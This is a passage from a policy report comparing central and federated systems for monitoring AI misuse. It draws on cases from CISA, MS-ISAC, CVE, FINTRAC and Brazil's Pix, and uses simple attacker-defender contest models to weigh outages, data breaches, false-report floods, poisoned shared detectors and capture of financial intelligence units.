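The comparison is harder for cases that cross several nodes. The fraud ring from earlier sections had accounts at four AI firms. A hub that holds all the records can link the accounts whenever it is running, which is 99% of the time. A federated network can link all four only when all four firms' systems are running, which is 0.99<sup>4</sup>, or about 96% of the time. But the chance that all four are down and nobody sees any part of the ring is one in 100 million.

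All of this assumes that the nodes fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each node's downtime comes from something that stops all ten at once, such as a fault at a shared cloud provider.

| Design | Average coverage | Time with some gap | Time with no coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 99% | 1% (3.7 days a year) | 1% (3.7 days a year) |
| Ten independent nodes | 99% | 9.6% (35 days) | Practically none |
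| Ten nodes with some shared downtime | 99% | 8.7% (32 days) | 0.1% (9 hours) |

The ten nodes are still ten times less likely to all fail at once than the hub is to fail, but they no longer have the far larger advantage they would have if their failures were independent. Adding more nodes would not restore that advantage, because a hundred nodes with the same shared weakness would also all be down for nine hours a year.

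Shared suppliers have caused failures like this. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The affected airlines, hospitals and banks had separate security teams and budgets, but they had bought the same monitoring software. AI companies could be in the same position if they all used one supplier's classifier to detect misuse.

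In the table, a failed hub also means a complete loss of monitoring, which is right only if firms have stopped monitoring for themselves. If AI companies and banks keep watching their own customers, an outage at the hub leaves their findings unlinked and their reports waiting in a queue. A week's delay matters little for a study of trends, but a report about a money mule's account is needed within the hour, before the ring empties the account.

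### Backups and neglect

A monitoring system has a backup only where at least two monitors cover the same activity. Dividing the economy among ten nodes does not create that overlap. If the banks' node fails, the telecoms node can't monitor bank transfers.

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that public administrators were wrong to treat all duplication between government agencies as waste. Each independent backup multiplies the chance of total failure by its own chance of failure, so reliability improves much faster than cost rises. If two independent monitors were each down 1% of the time, both would be down at once 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. Landau also pointed out that the American constitution contains a lot of duplication, such as two chambers of Congress and parallel federal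 and state courts.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan described three ways in which adding guards might fail to make nuclear sites safer. Extra parts can interact and bring the whole system down. People who know that others are responsible too may do less themselves. An organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

If one monitor working alone follows up 90% of serious leads, two independent monitors that are just as careful would together follow up 99%. But if each assumes that the other will deal with the awkward cases and follows up only 60%, together they would follow up 84%, which is worse than the single monitor. Each must follow up more than about 68% for the pair to do better than the single monitor.

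Both Landau's and Sagan's arguments apply to AI misuse. Monitoring already overlaps without anybody planning it, because a bank, a telecoms company and a voice-cloning firm all see parts of the same fraud. But a chatbot company may spend less on investigating users if it believes that banks will block the payments, and a bank may relax if it believes that a national hub is looking. Both hubs and federated networks can therefore lead to neglect. Regulators can limit it by making one organisation responsible for each kind of case and by testing what each monitor would catch on its own.

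### CISA loses a third of its staff

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is the closest thing the United States has to a hub for cyber defence. It lost roughly 1,000 employees between President Trump's return to office and June 2025 (Geller, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*, 2025). In February 2026 its acting director told a House subcommittee that only 888 of the remaining 2,341 would keep working if Congress failed to fund the homeland security department (Gottumukkala, *Potential DHS Shutdown Impacts*, 2026).

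Funding ran out that month, and the shutdown was still going on 16 April (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA resources 'more limited than I would like' amid shutdown*, 2026). The 888 were 38% of the remaining staff but, because of earlier staff cuts, only about a quarter of the staff that CISA had at the start of 2025.

The agency's operations centre stayed open around the clock, and staff could still respond to imminent threats and pass on urgent information about incidents. In *Funding Lapse and Security Gaps* (McNeill, Andersen and Allan, 2026), Nick Andersen, the next acting director, testified that planning, outreach and much of the agency's work with industry stopped or shrank. Gottumukkala had explained that a shutdown would disrupt this work most because the law lets staff continue work that protects life and property, and it is hard to show that preventive work addresses an imminent threat.

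A hub for AI misuse would probably fail in the same way. The desk that receives urgent reports would keep running, but the analysts who compare old cases to find links between firms would lose their jobs. Outsiders might not notice for months, because firms could still file reports and get acknowledgements.

The length of the interruptions matters as much as their severity. By 25 March 2026 the Coast Guard, which is in the same department as CISA, had gone without funding for 85 of the previous 176 days. The 1% in the calculation above may be reasonable for a computer fault, but it is far too optimistic for a body whose funding depends on an annual vote in a divided legislature.

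The officials who gave this testimony wanted Congress to restore their budgets, so they had reason to stress the damage, and they wrote mostly about what "could" or "may" happen. Industry leaders and state and local officials similarly told a senator that the agency had become less responsive and less supportive, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). Greig also reports the departure of David Stern, the driving force behind the agency's programme for warning organisations about ransomware. One person can be a hub's single point of failure if nobody else knows how something works.

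Rebuilding CISA has been much slower than cutting it. In March 2026 Andersen planned to hire more than 300 people, but in September roughly 250 prospective hires were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) and other Democrats, the homeland security secretary has said that rebuilding will start only when the Senate confirms a permanent director and will then take about a year or longer. The administration's 2027 budget proposed to eliminate nearly 900 more positions.

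### The Multi-State ISAC

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, serves American state and local governments, including school districts, hospitals and police departments. For more than twenty years, federal money let members join for free. The government announced a $10 million cut in March 2025, and the centre's emergency funding ran out at the end of September, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025).

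The centre had 18,574 members, including every state and territory, when its funding ended. Eight months later, membership had fallen 70% to 5,618, including 21 states, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The cut came to a little over $500 per member, but the lowest membership fee is now $1,495 a year. When Washington State left because of a budget deficit, nearly 500 local bodies also lost their access.

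Members that left no longer get the centre's ransomware alerts, its lists of technical traces that identify known attackers, or its advice on defence. They may also find it harder to buy affordable cyber insurance, because insurers take ISAC membership into account. But Kentucky reviewed its own programmes and concluded that its membership was not worth the money.

The centre's own ability to detect threats barely declined. It still collects data from about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, both down only slightly. Its chief executive, John Gilligan, said the quality of its threat information was as good as before. He is not neutral, because he is trying to attract paying members, but the sensor figures support him. The small towns that left had evidently received most of the protection while supplying little of the data.

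A network that relies on fees can lose the members least able to pay. In an AI misuse network, the large AI companies and banks could easily pay and would keep sharing data, while a small company that hosts open-weight models might drop out. The network would then lose data from some of the services it most needs to monitor, because small services suit cautious offenders. The members could cover small companies' fees by charging large firms more. The Center for Internet Security does this on a small scale, giving free or cheaper membership to 254 of the 1,592 members in its lowest price band.

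CISA described the end of the agreement as planned and said that it would support local governments directly, with grants, free scans for weaknesses, regional advisers and calls every two months for security teams. But CISA had already lost a third of its staff when it took on the job, and it paused much of its outreach within weeks, when the government shut down. These limits weakened what might have been a reasonable replacement. The local centre and CISA both relied on the homeland security department's budget, so they were less independent as backups for each other than they looked.

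### The sharing law and the reporting rule

The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information expired on the same day as the MS-ISAC's funding, at the end of September 2025, and a 43-day government shutdown followed. In the calculation's terms, the budget deadline was a shared cause that affected the agency, the centre and the law together.

Congress has renewed the cyber information-sharing law only for short periods because Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible, wanted any long renewal to bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). His concern is serious, but the stalemate shows how a monitoring system can stall over a dispute that has little to do with it.

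The effects seem to have been milder than many people feared. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or existing ones from sharing more. His experience may not be typical, because the alliance's members had already decided to cooperate, but it suggests that established relationships can survive a legal gap for a while. Most AI companies have no such relationships with banks or telecoms firms, so they would be among the newcomers discouraged by an uncertain law.

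Legal protection alone did not keep participants sharing, either. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general audited the automated system through which CISA exchanges technical signs of attacks with companies and agencies, and found that the number of signs shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, while the 2015 law was in force. One federal agency had stopped sending its data because of security concerns. A central exchange that gets most of its material from one contributor can therefore collapse without an outage or a budget cut.

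The US has also struggled to bring a central reporting duty into force. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to tell CISA about major cyber incidents. CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 legal deadline for completing them. It then aimed for May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026*, 2025) and later for September (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The shutdown paused the work and led CISA to cancel seven planned public consultation meetings.

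The final rule reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. Weak funding isn't the only cause of the delay. Many companies asked for a narrower rule that fitted better with other federal reporting duties, and an agency that ignored them might have received the defensive, low-quality reports that banks send. Even so, the country still has no central stream of reports more than four years after Congress decided it needed one.

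### One list of software flaws

The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known software flaw a unique number, so that software makers, computer emergency response teams (CERTs) and security teams know they are discussing the same flaw. The nonprofit MITRE runs it under a US government contract. Hundreds of organisations assign numbers for their own products or fields, so the programme is partly distributed, but they all rely on MITRE's central coordination.

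On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the board of the CVE programme, which lists known software vulnerabilities, that its contract would end the next day. CISA extended the contract for eleven months within about a day, and the list kept running. This showed that security teams around the world relied on a shared service that one government could end by failing to renew a contract. In June 2026 lawmakers were planning to write CISA's role in the programme into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). That would make it harder for the agency to drop the programme by accident, but the money would still come from one government.

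Other organisations looked for ways to reduce the dependence. Members of the CVE board announced a nonprofit foundation intended to take over the programme and find several funders. In May 2025, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened a European vulnerability database, which EU law had required before the scare. Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre, CIRCL, launched a decentralised numbering system called GCVE. Each participating organisation includes its own number in every identifier it issues, so two organisations can't issue the same identifier even without consulting each other. GCVE reserves one of these numbers for existing CVE entries so that they fit into the new system.

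The drawback is that two organisations can now give the same flaw different names. Someone has to match the two entries, because otherwise a security team may fix a flaw twice or think it has fixed one that it hasn't. GCVE also needs someone to maintain its directory of participants, though a directory is easier to copy and much cheaper to run than a full service.

A federated system for AI misuse would need something similar, perhaps shared codes for types of misuse and for cases under investigation. It could adopt GCVE's numbering method from the start. But the three chatbot firms in the fraud ring example would each describe different behaviour, so numbering would only help once somebody had worked out that it all belonged to one case.

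### Europe's national CERTs

The EU's system is deliberately distributed, so if one country's CERT loses its budget, the other 26 keep operating. A 2016 directive required every member country to have a national CERT and connected the CERTs in a network, for which ENISA provides the secretariat.

The network's main weakness was poor information sharing between its members. The European Commission evaluated the directive in 2020 and found that Europe had little shared awareness of threats and no joint response to crises. Governments did not share information systematically, and they gave their CERTs very different resources. The Commission was proposing a stronger law at the time, so it had reason to emphasise the faults, but its conclusion is what one would expect because a national CERT answers to its own government and gets little credit for warning its neighbours.

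The new directive, NIS2, requires countries to inform one another of significant incidents that affect more than one of them. Countries had until October 2024 to write it into national law. The following month the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to do so fully. CISA's missing rule left the whole US without its planned reporting duty, while the late European laws left most of the EU with patchy coverage. Patchy coverage still helps the countries that have it, but it may do little against an offender who can choose to operate from a country that doesn't.

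Distributed systems can also be slow. Suppose a bank discovers the phone number that the voice-cloning ring uses. It tells the banks' centre, the banks' centre tells the telecoms centre, and the telecoms centre tells the firm that issued the number. If each organisation waits until the next working day to pass on the warning, it reaches the firm on the fourth day. A hub could remove a step or two, and direct contact between the bank and the telecoms firm would bypass both centres.

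### Did anyone measure the harm?

No one has published an estimate of how many attacks succeeded because CISA lost staff, the MS-ISAC lost members or the sharing law lapsed. The Democrats who asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to study the cuts at CISA wrote in August 2026 that little is known about their effects. GAO was still deciding whether to do the study, according to Greig. The available figures describe only the monitors, counting their employees, members, sensors and days without funding.

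In 2023, before the cuts, GAO recommended that the government develop ways to measure whether sharing cyber threat information produces results, and that CISA assess whether the existing mix of central and sector-specific methods was the best one. Without such measurements from before 2025, there is no baseline for judging the damage since.

Researchers could still learn from the MS-ISAC's losses by comparing the nearly 500 local bodies in Washington State that lost access with similar towns in the fifteen states that pay for all their local governments, and counting the ransomware attacks that shut down public services in each group. The Washington bodies lost access because of the state's deficit, whatever they thought of the service. A simple comparison between towns that left and towns that stayed would mislead, because the towns that left tend to be poorer and may have had weaker defences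 anyway.

Anyone counting attacks on towns that have left a monitoring centre would have to be careful about where they got the counts. Those towns no longer send the centre information, so its records would show fewer attacks on them even if the real number had risen. Similarly, if a hub for AI misuse lost its funding, reports of fraud would drop in the year of the cut, and a finance ministry could take the drop as a sign that it had spent too much on monitoring.

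## Is a central monitor a better target for attackers?

Attackers choose their targets, and a central hub for monitoring AI misuse would be worth more to them than any single firm's records, though it could also afford better protection than most firms. Dividing the data among smaller sites therefore helps only if those sites can defend themselves. Intruders have stolen millions of records from central systems, but they have also stolen data from several organisations at once through a shared supplier.

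### What an attacker would find

The victim complaints held by the hub would be useful to other criminals, because each one would identify somebody who has paid a scammer and describe the story that worked. Offenders would want to know whether investigators had linked their accounts, and a foreign intelligence service would want to know which of its operations the police had noticed.

Developers' reports would also be valuable to attackers. If every AI company told the hub how its safeguards had failed, the reports would amount to a list of weaknesses, some not yet fixed, in all the leading models.

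Someone planning a large fraud could gain more from shutting the hub down for a day, or deleting a few records, than from reading its data. Under a federated design, they would have to disable monitoring separately at the banks, telecoms firms and AI companies.

### A simple contest

Suppose the chance of a breach is *a* ÷ (*a* + *d*), where *a* is the attacker's effort and *d* is the defender's. Economists call this a Tullock contest. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes it as well suited to decisions about cybersecurity spending, because extra effort always helps, but by less each time.

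Suppose the data is worth 100, the attacker's effort is 1 and the defence budget is 4. A hub that holds all the data has a 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20% chance of a breach, so it loses 20 on average.

If the data and the budget are instead divided equally among five nodes, each has data worth 20 and a defence of 0.8. An attacker who spreads the effort evenly puts 0.2 into each node, and each again has a 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 20% chance of a breach, so the average loss is still 20. If the attacker puts everything into one node, the chance of breaching it rises to 56%, but it holds only a fifth of the data, so the average loss falls to 11.

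Some security costs don't shrink with the size of the site, such as paying someone to watch for intruders at night. If every site must spend 0.4 on these, the hub keeps 3.6 for its defence and loses about 22. The five nodes together spend half their budget on these fixed costs, which leaves each with 0.4 for its defence, and they lose up to 33.

| Average loss | Hub | Five nodes, effort spread evenly | Five nodes, only one attacked | Five nodes with the same flaw |
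|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed cost | 20 | 20 | 11 | 56 |
| Fixed cost of 0.4 per site | 22 | 33 | 14 | 71 |

The last column, which covers five nodes that run the same software, has by far the worst result. An attacker who finds a flaw in that software can use it against every node, so they don't have to divide their effort.

The pattern of losses also differs, even though the averages are equal. The hub has a 20% chance of losing everything. Five nodes under an evenly spread attack have a 67% chance of losing something, but only one chance in 3,125 of losing everything. Splitting is therefore a very good defence against an attacker who wants to blind all monitoring at once, provided the breaches are independent.

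Splitting records across nodes is a poor defence for one particular record. An offender who wants to see the file on his own account, and knows which node holds it, can put all his effort there and succeed 56% of the time, compared with 20% at the hub. But to learn how records at all five nodes are connected, he has to breach all five.

### Does a bigger prize attract more effort?

So far the attacker's effort has been fixed, but a more valuable target would probably attract more of it. Let *V* be the value of the data and *k* the attacker's cost per unit of effort. An attacker who wants the largest gain after costs will put in √(*Vd*/*k*) − *d* units of effort. If *k* is 16, this comes to 1 unit against the hub or 0.2 against each of the five nodes, the same total as before. In this model, then, keeping all the records in one place does not by itself attract extra effort.

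A central hub attracts more effort from attackers if linked records are worth more than the same records kept apart. Suppose linking them raises the hub's value from 100 to 150. The attacker's best effort then more than doubles, to 2.1, the chance of a breach rises to 35%, and the average loss rises from 20 to 52. This would apply to an AI misuse hub because its purpose is to link records from different firms.

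Weakly defended nodes also attract more effort from attackers. When fixed costs cut each node's defence to 0.4, the same attacker raises the effort against each from 0.2 to 0.3, and the average loss from the five rises from 33 to 43. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (2025) checks a similar model against attacks reported between 2014 and 2020. It found that smaller organisations can afford less security and face more attempted attacks.

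### What the published models add

The tie in expected damage between one site and five is a known result. Hausken and Levitin (2008) showed in *Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity* that splitting a system into equal parts does not reduce the expected damage when the attacker spreads effort evenly, even if splitting costs nothing, and that any cost of splitting makes the outcome worse.

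Hausken and Levitin's formula also raises each side's effort to a power *m*, the "intensity" of the contest, which measures how much a small advantage in resources matters. If *m* is 2, the hub above has a breach chance of 1² ÷ (1² + 4²), or about 6%. High intensity favours the side that spends more, so a defender who outspends the attacker should avoid any split that lowers it, while a defender with fewer resources should prefer one that does. Their examples come from warfare and industry, and it is hard to say whether intensity would rise or fall if a country spread its misuse records among firms.

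They also found that splitting becomes more attractive if the system has spare capacity, because the surviving parts can still do the job. This applies to keeping a monitor running but not to preventing theft, since every stolen record is a loss however many others stay safe. *Data survivability vs. security in information systems* (Levitin, Hausken and colleagues, 2012) considers data divided into blocks that are useless unless someone has them all. Using more blocks makes the data harder to steal but also easier to lose, since the owner needs every block too.

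Economists who study networks tend to favour a central hub. Goyal and Vigier (2014), in *Attack, defence and contagion in networks*, found that in a wide variety of circumstances the best design is a star, in which every node connects only to the centre and all the defence is placed there. They also identified conditions under which several hubs are better. Dziubiński and Goyal (2012) found that if defence is affordable and reliable, the best network has few links, with either its centre or every node protected, but if defence is expensive, a dense network without a centre is better.

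Stupak (2023), in *Secure and efficient networks*, challenges the preference for star networks. In his model, nodes with more links are more valuable, and the attacker can see the network but not which nodes are protected. The protected star is the most secure design but the least efficient, because messages between outer nodes must pass through the centre. When defences are scarce, the best network is often a fully connected core of a few nodes with the others loosely attached. For AI misuse, the core could be the largest AI companies and banks. Stupak also cites Hoyer and Jaegher's finding that a star is the worst design if the designer cannot protect any nodes.

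These economists value a network for the connections it keeps, so their results apply more to a monitor's ability to function than to the secrecy of its files. But their work and the simple contest model both imply that a country that builds a hub has to spend generously on defending it.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) draws on a finding by Kunreuther and Heal that one organisation's weak protection raises its neighbours' risk. Each member of a federated network therefore bears only part of the losses from its own carelessness, so together they spend too little on security. They could correct this by setting minimum security standards, though strict ones might exclude the small voice-cloning firms whose records they need.

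### Breaches of central systems

The worst and oldest of the central breaches came to light in June 2015, when the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel department, discovered that intruders had stolen records of background investigations into current, former and prospective federal employees and contractors. According to OPM, the intruders took 21.5 million people's Social Security numbers. About 5.6 million of the records included fingerprints, which people cannot replace as they would a payment card. Grand Forks Air Force Base's *OPM acts to protect federal workers, others from cyber threats* lists health, criminal and financial histories and some of the investigators' interview notes among the stolen material. OPM found the intrusion only because it was investigating another one. Like a misuse hub's files, the stolen records contained intimate details about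 millions of people, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

In January 2024, an intruder spent up to three days in a device attached to CISA's chemical security system. Chemical plants had used the system to submit lists of hazardous chemicals, assessments of their own vulnerabilities, site security plans and details of staff to be checked against a terrorist database. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* (2024) reports no evidence that the intruder took data or got beyond the device, and the files were encrypted. But CISA could not rule out access to submissions dating back to 2007, and the number of people potentially affected made the breach a "major incident" under federal law.

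Collecting little data made it harder to warn people after the breach. CISA had no authority to collect the addresses of the people it vetted, so the intruder could not take them from the agency. But CISA also could not warn those people itself, and five months after the breach it had to ask their employers to do so.

Canada's financial intelligence unit, FINTRAC, detected an intrusion on 2 March 2024 and took its corporate systems offline. FINTRAC (2024) stated that the incident did not involve its intelligence systems, and later that month it reported no evidence that anyone had removed information. The main damage came from the shutdown. *Fintrac was hacked a year ago* (Brownell, 2025) reports that the web form for suspicious transaction reports stayed down until late August. Small payment firms had to store most of their reports, and one start-up's chief executive estimated that entering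 the backlog would take 400 hours. The executive added that any suspicious money would be gone by then.

The incident barely affected the large banks, which send 96% of the reports FINTRAC receives, because they used a separate data feed that kept working. FINTRAC made over 2,400 disclosures to law enforcement after the incident, 35% more than in the previous year. A hub with two independent reporting channels can therefore keep working fairly well after a breach. But the firms that lost access were the small and new ones, where an AI misuse monitor would most need help.

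Attackers have also targeted information about whom investigators are watching. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity in a system that stores records of whom its surveillance targets communicate with, but not what they say. *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that the breach exposed targets' phone numbers, citing people familiar with the Justice Department's notice to Congress. A foreign intelligence service with such a list could work out which of its agents were being watched and stop using them. Press reports linked the intrusion to China, but the FBI has not publicly named a culprit. The system also held personal information on the subjects of investigations, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026).

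The FBI said the intruder got in through a third party, and CISA's intruder came in through a device from an outside supplier. A hub is often only as secure as its suppliers and everyone allowed to search it. Hundreds of agencies can search FinCEN's data.

### Breaches of nodes

Hackers have also breached distributed surveillance records. In the campaign known as Salt Typhoon, hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into several telecoms companies, each of which handled wiretap requests for its own customers. CISA and the FBI confirmed that the hackers stole call records and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders. Nextgov/FCW reported that the hackers also targeted the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 election campaign. The hackers had the resources to attack many nodes at once, and under the contest model, splitting a system gives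 no advantage against such attackers.

Brazil offers the fairest comparison between a central system and nodes, because its central bank announces even tiny leaks from Pix, the national instant-payment system. A Pix key is a phone number, email address or other identifier that stands in for a bank account. On 20 and 21 July 2025 someone gained improper access to key data through Sisbajud, a system that connects judges to the central bank so they can search for people's assets. Officials first announced that 11 million keys were affected, but a day later corrected this to 46,893,242 keys belonging to 11,003,398 people, as Correio da Manhã's *Vazamento de dados afeta 11 milhões de pessoas* (2025) reports. The data included names, taxpayer numbers and account numbers, but no passwords or balances, according to Itabira Online.

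For leaks at single institutions, Congresso em Foco, Mercado&Consumo (2023) and Rápido no Ar give the central bank's figures.

| Where the leak occurred | Kind of body | Pix keys exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sisbajud | Central search system | 46,893,242 |
| Banese | Regional bank | 414,526 |
| Abastece Aí | Payment service | 137,285 |
| BTG Pactual | Bank | 8,032 |
| Caixa | Bank | 644 |
| Phi | Payment firm | 238 |

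The central leak exposed about 84 times as many keys as the other five leaks in the table combined. But leaks at single institutions happened far more often, and the Caixa leak was the sixteenth incident since Pix began in 2020. This fits the contest model, which predicts that nodes suffer frequent small losses instead of a rare large one. However, the table omits most of the other incidents, and one central breach can't show how often such breaches occur.

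Some institutions leaked data about other institutions' customers. When the lender Credifit lost control of Pix data in April 2026, Banco Central do Brasil (2026) said the keys belonged to customers of "some institutions", in the plural. Weak security at one company can thus expose people who have never dealt with it, which is an example of the problem Kunreuther and Heal describe. The central bank also warned that fraudsters might use the data to make their approaches more convincing.

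Around the end of June 2025, a breach at a shared supplier led to a costlier loss. Criminals got into the systems of C&M Software, which connects financial firms to Brazil's payment system, and took money from the reserve accounts of at least six institutions. LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America, reports estimates from 400 million to 3 billion reais, including a preliminary central bank figure of 800 million. The criminals were after money, not monitoring data, but the same route would work equally well against a federated monitor whose members all used one company's software to exchange findings.

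### Floods of false reports

An attacker who can't break into a monitor might try to overwhelm it with false reports. AI makes plausible complaints easy to write, and analysts have to open each one before they can dismiss it.

Suppose a hub receives 1,000 genuine reports a day and can read 1,200. If an attacker adds 1,000 false ones that look the same, the hub reads 60% of the genuine reports. Five sector centres with the same total staff could each read 240 reports a day and would each receive 200 genuine ones. If the attacker sends all the false reports to one centre, that centre reads only 20% of its genuine reports, but the other four read all of theirs, so together the five centres read 84%.

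Flooding a central monitor with reports causes more general disruption than flooding a sector-level system, but a sector-level system is more vulnerable to a flood meant to hide one crime, because the offender can aim it at the only centre likely to receive the complaint. Sector centres could reduce this weakness by lending one another analysts.

A hub has a compensating advantage: it receives reports from everywhere, so it can detect the same false story submitted under many names. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) similarly argues that spam filters protect people better when one company improves a single filter with data from a very large number of users. It adds that centralisation makes a compromise of the central system more serious.

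FINTRAC's backlog gives some idea of what a sudden surge of reports does, although the surge was not hostile. Thousands of small firms had to file their stored reports by 31 March 2025, and Suzanne Creighton, an anti-money-laundering consultant, predicted that the agency would "get swamped". It is unclear whether it was. The surge came only from firms that send 4% of the agency's reports, and an attacker would not be limited in that way.

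A hub's exposure to attack depends heavily on who may report to it. A bank that files under its own name can lose its licence for inventing customers, and the hub can quickly call it to check a report. A public form has neither safeguard, but closing it would prevent victims from reporting. The sensible compromise is to handle public complaints separately, so that a flood of them cannot delay the banks' reports.

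A rival or an abusive former partner might also file false reports about an innocent person in the hope that firms will close that person's accounts. The damage would spread furthest where a hub passes its warnings to every sector, and nearly as far in a federated network whose members act on one another's findings without checking them. A sector-level system would limit the damage to one sector because it doesn't share warnings between sectors, which is also why it misses fraud rings that cross them.

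### Corrupted contributions to a shared model

Federated learning, in which firms train a common detector without pooling their records, is open to a kind of attack that a central monitor largely avoids. A dishonest firm, or an intruder inside an honest one, can send the central server misleading changes to the detector. The finished detector might then miss one kind of fraud, or flag so many innocent customers that banks stop trusting it.

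Attackers can feed false records to a hub too, but the hub can compare them with others. If one bank reports a transfer, the receiving bank should have a matching entry. A federated server can't inspect the records behind the changes it receives. Some privacy-enhancing technologies also hide each firm's separate changes from the server, which protects customers but makes a bad contribution harder to trace.

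The server can limit the influence of any contribution that differs sharply from the rest. But an honest firm that is the first to meet a new kind of fraud will also send an unusual contribution. In the case of the voice-cloning ring, the one speech company involved might be that firm, and a server that limits unusual contributions would discount what the company had learned.

A better safeguard is to test each new version of the model on confirmed cases that members did not help supply, and to return to the previous version if the new one does worse. The test set would need to cover many kinds of crime, since a corrupted model could perform normally on everything except the fraud its saboteur wanted to protect.

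Dishonest members are easier to catch in federated designs that share answers instead of a model. If a firm denies having seen a card number but the bank's records show a payment from that card to the firm, the bank can tell that the answer is false. A dishonest member could still learn from the questions, because a bank that asks about a card reveals that it suspects the cardholder. Members therefore need to log every query and restrict who can see it, which the smallest firms are likely to find hardest to afford.

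## Could governments or companies capture the monitor?

A government, security agency or AI company may be able to control a monitor lawfully, without breaking in, by choosing its head, funding it or supplying its staff. The best evidence comes from financial intelligence units (FIUs), because governments have used the powers of several against their critics. Splitting a monitor into nodes makes it harder for one party to control all of it, but it also puts each node closer to the industry it watches and gives outsiders more bodies to scrutinise.

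### What each captor would want

| Captor | Selective cases | Suppressed findings | Reports used as leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government of the day | Analysts chase the opposition's fake accounts and ignore the ruling party's | Officials delay a report that embarrasses a friendly company | A minister threatens to publish a developer's safety failures unless it cooperates on something else |
| Security agencies | Analysts hunt foreign spies and neglect fraud | An agency hides a model's weakness because it is exploiting it | An agency offers a developer leniency in exchange for a user's conversations |
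| Firms being watched | Large developers steer attention towards small rivals | Staff play down a failure at a company that funds them | Firms use a rival's report to win its customers |

Capture is hard to prove because every monitor has to choose its cases. A hub that puts spies ahead of romance scams may have judged spies more dangerous. A fairer test is whether the hub would have decided the same way on the same evidence if the subject had been a friend instead of an opponent. Outsiders can apply that test only if they can see the cases the hub dropped.

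### The rules for financial intelligence units

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects each financial intelligence unit (FIU) to decide for itself what to analyse, request and pass on. An FIU may sit inside a ministry or police force, but its core functions must be distinct from its host's. It must also be able to get its resources without undue political, government or industry influence.

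The Egmont Group (2025), a network through which more than 170 FIUs exchange information, makes these standards binding on its members. In November 2025 it added 18 detailed requirements to its charter. Governments must appoint an FIU's head on merit and may dismiss them only for documented poor performance or breach of duty. An FIU inside a larger body needs its own servers and premises, and the host must not have access to its data. Members have until the end of November 2028 to comply, and until then the group won't penalise any that are making visible efforts.

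Most of this would suit an AI misuse hub without much change, but the mandate would be harder to adapt. An FIU works on money laundering and terrorist financing, which are legally defined crimes, whereas AI misuse includes covert political campaigns. An official who wanted to harass an opposition movement could plausibly describe its volunteers' posts as an influence operation.

Formal assessments of FIUs have not been very demanding. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Intelligence Units (FIUs), the U.S. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2023) reports that reviewers in FATF's latest round of peer reviews had rated 74 of 158 jurisdictions compliant with the standard on FIUs, 69 largely compliant and 15 partially compliant. None failed, though the Egmont Group had by then suspended or expelled several members.

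### Suspension from the Egmont Group

The Egmont Group suspended Nigeria in July 2017. According to its *Co-Chairs' Statement* (2017), the Nigerian FIU had repeatedly failed to address concerns about protecting confidential reports. The law also left unclear whether the FIU was independent of the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, the anti-corruption agency that housed it. Nigeria changed its legislation, and the group lifted the suspension in September 2018 (Egmont Group, 2018). Olowookere, in *EGMONT Group Lifts Embargo on Nigeria*, reports that the FIU had moved to the central bank in the meantime.

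Nigeria is the clearest example of outside pressure working, because its government rewrote a law within fifteen months to rejoin the group. The pressure worked because the FIU wanted something only the other members could give it. The same meeting that readmitted Nigeria suspended El Salvador, whose FIU had failed to meet the independence standard despite efforts to change the law. No comparable group exists for AI misuse monitors, though one could form if countries began to exchange evidence about offenders.

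Colombia's case is less straightforward. In September 2024 President Gustavo Petro read on television from a confidential document that his country had received through the network. It suggested that the previous, conservative government had paid an Israeli company $11 million in cash for Pegasus spyware (ABC News, *Anti-money laundering group suspends Colombia after President Petro declassifies confidential report*). The public had a strong interest in knowing this because Petro said the previous government had used the spyware against activists. But a president who chooses which secret files to disclose can choose only those that damage his predecessor. The Egmont Group cut Colombia off from its secure network, and UIAF (2026), the Colombian FIU, later listed its compliance with an action plan for regaining access among the year's achievements.

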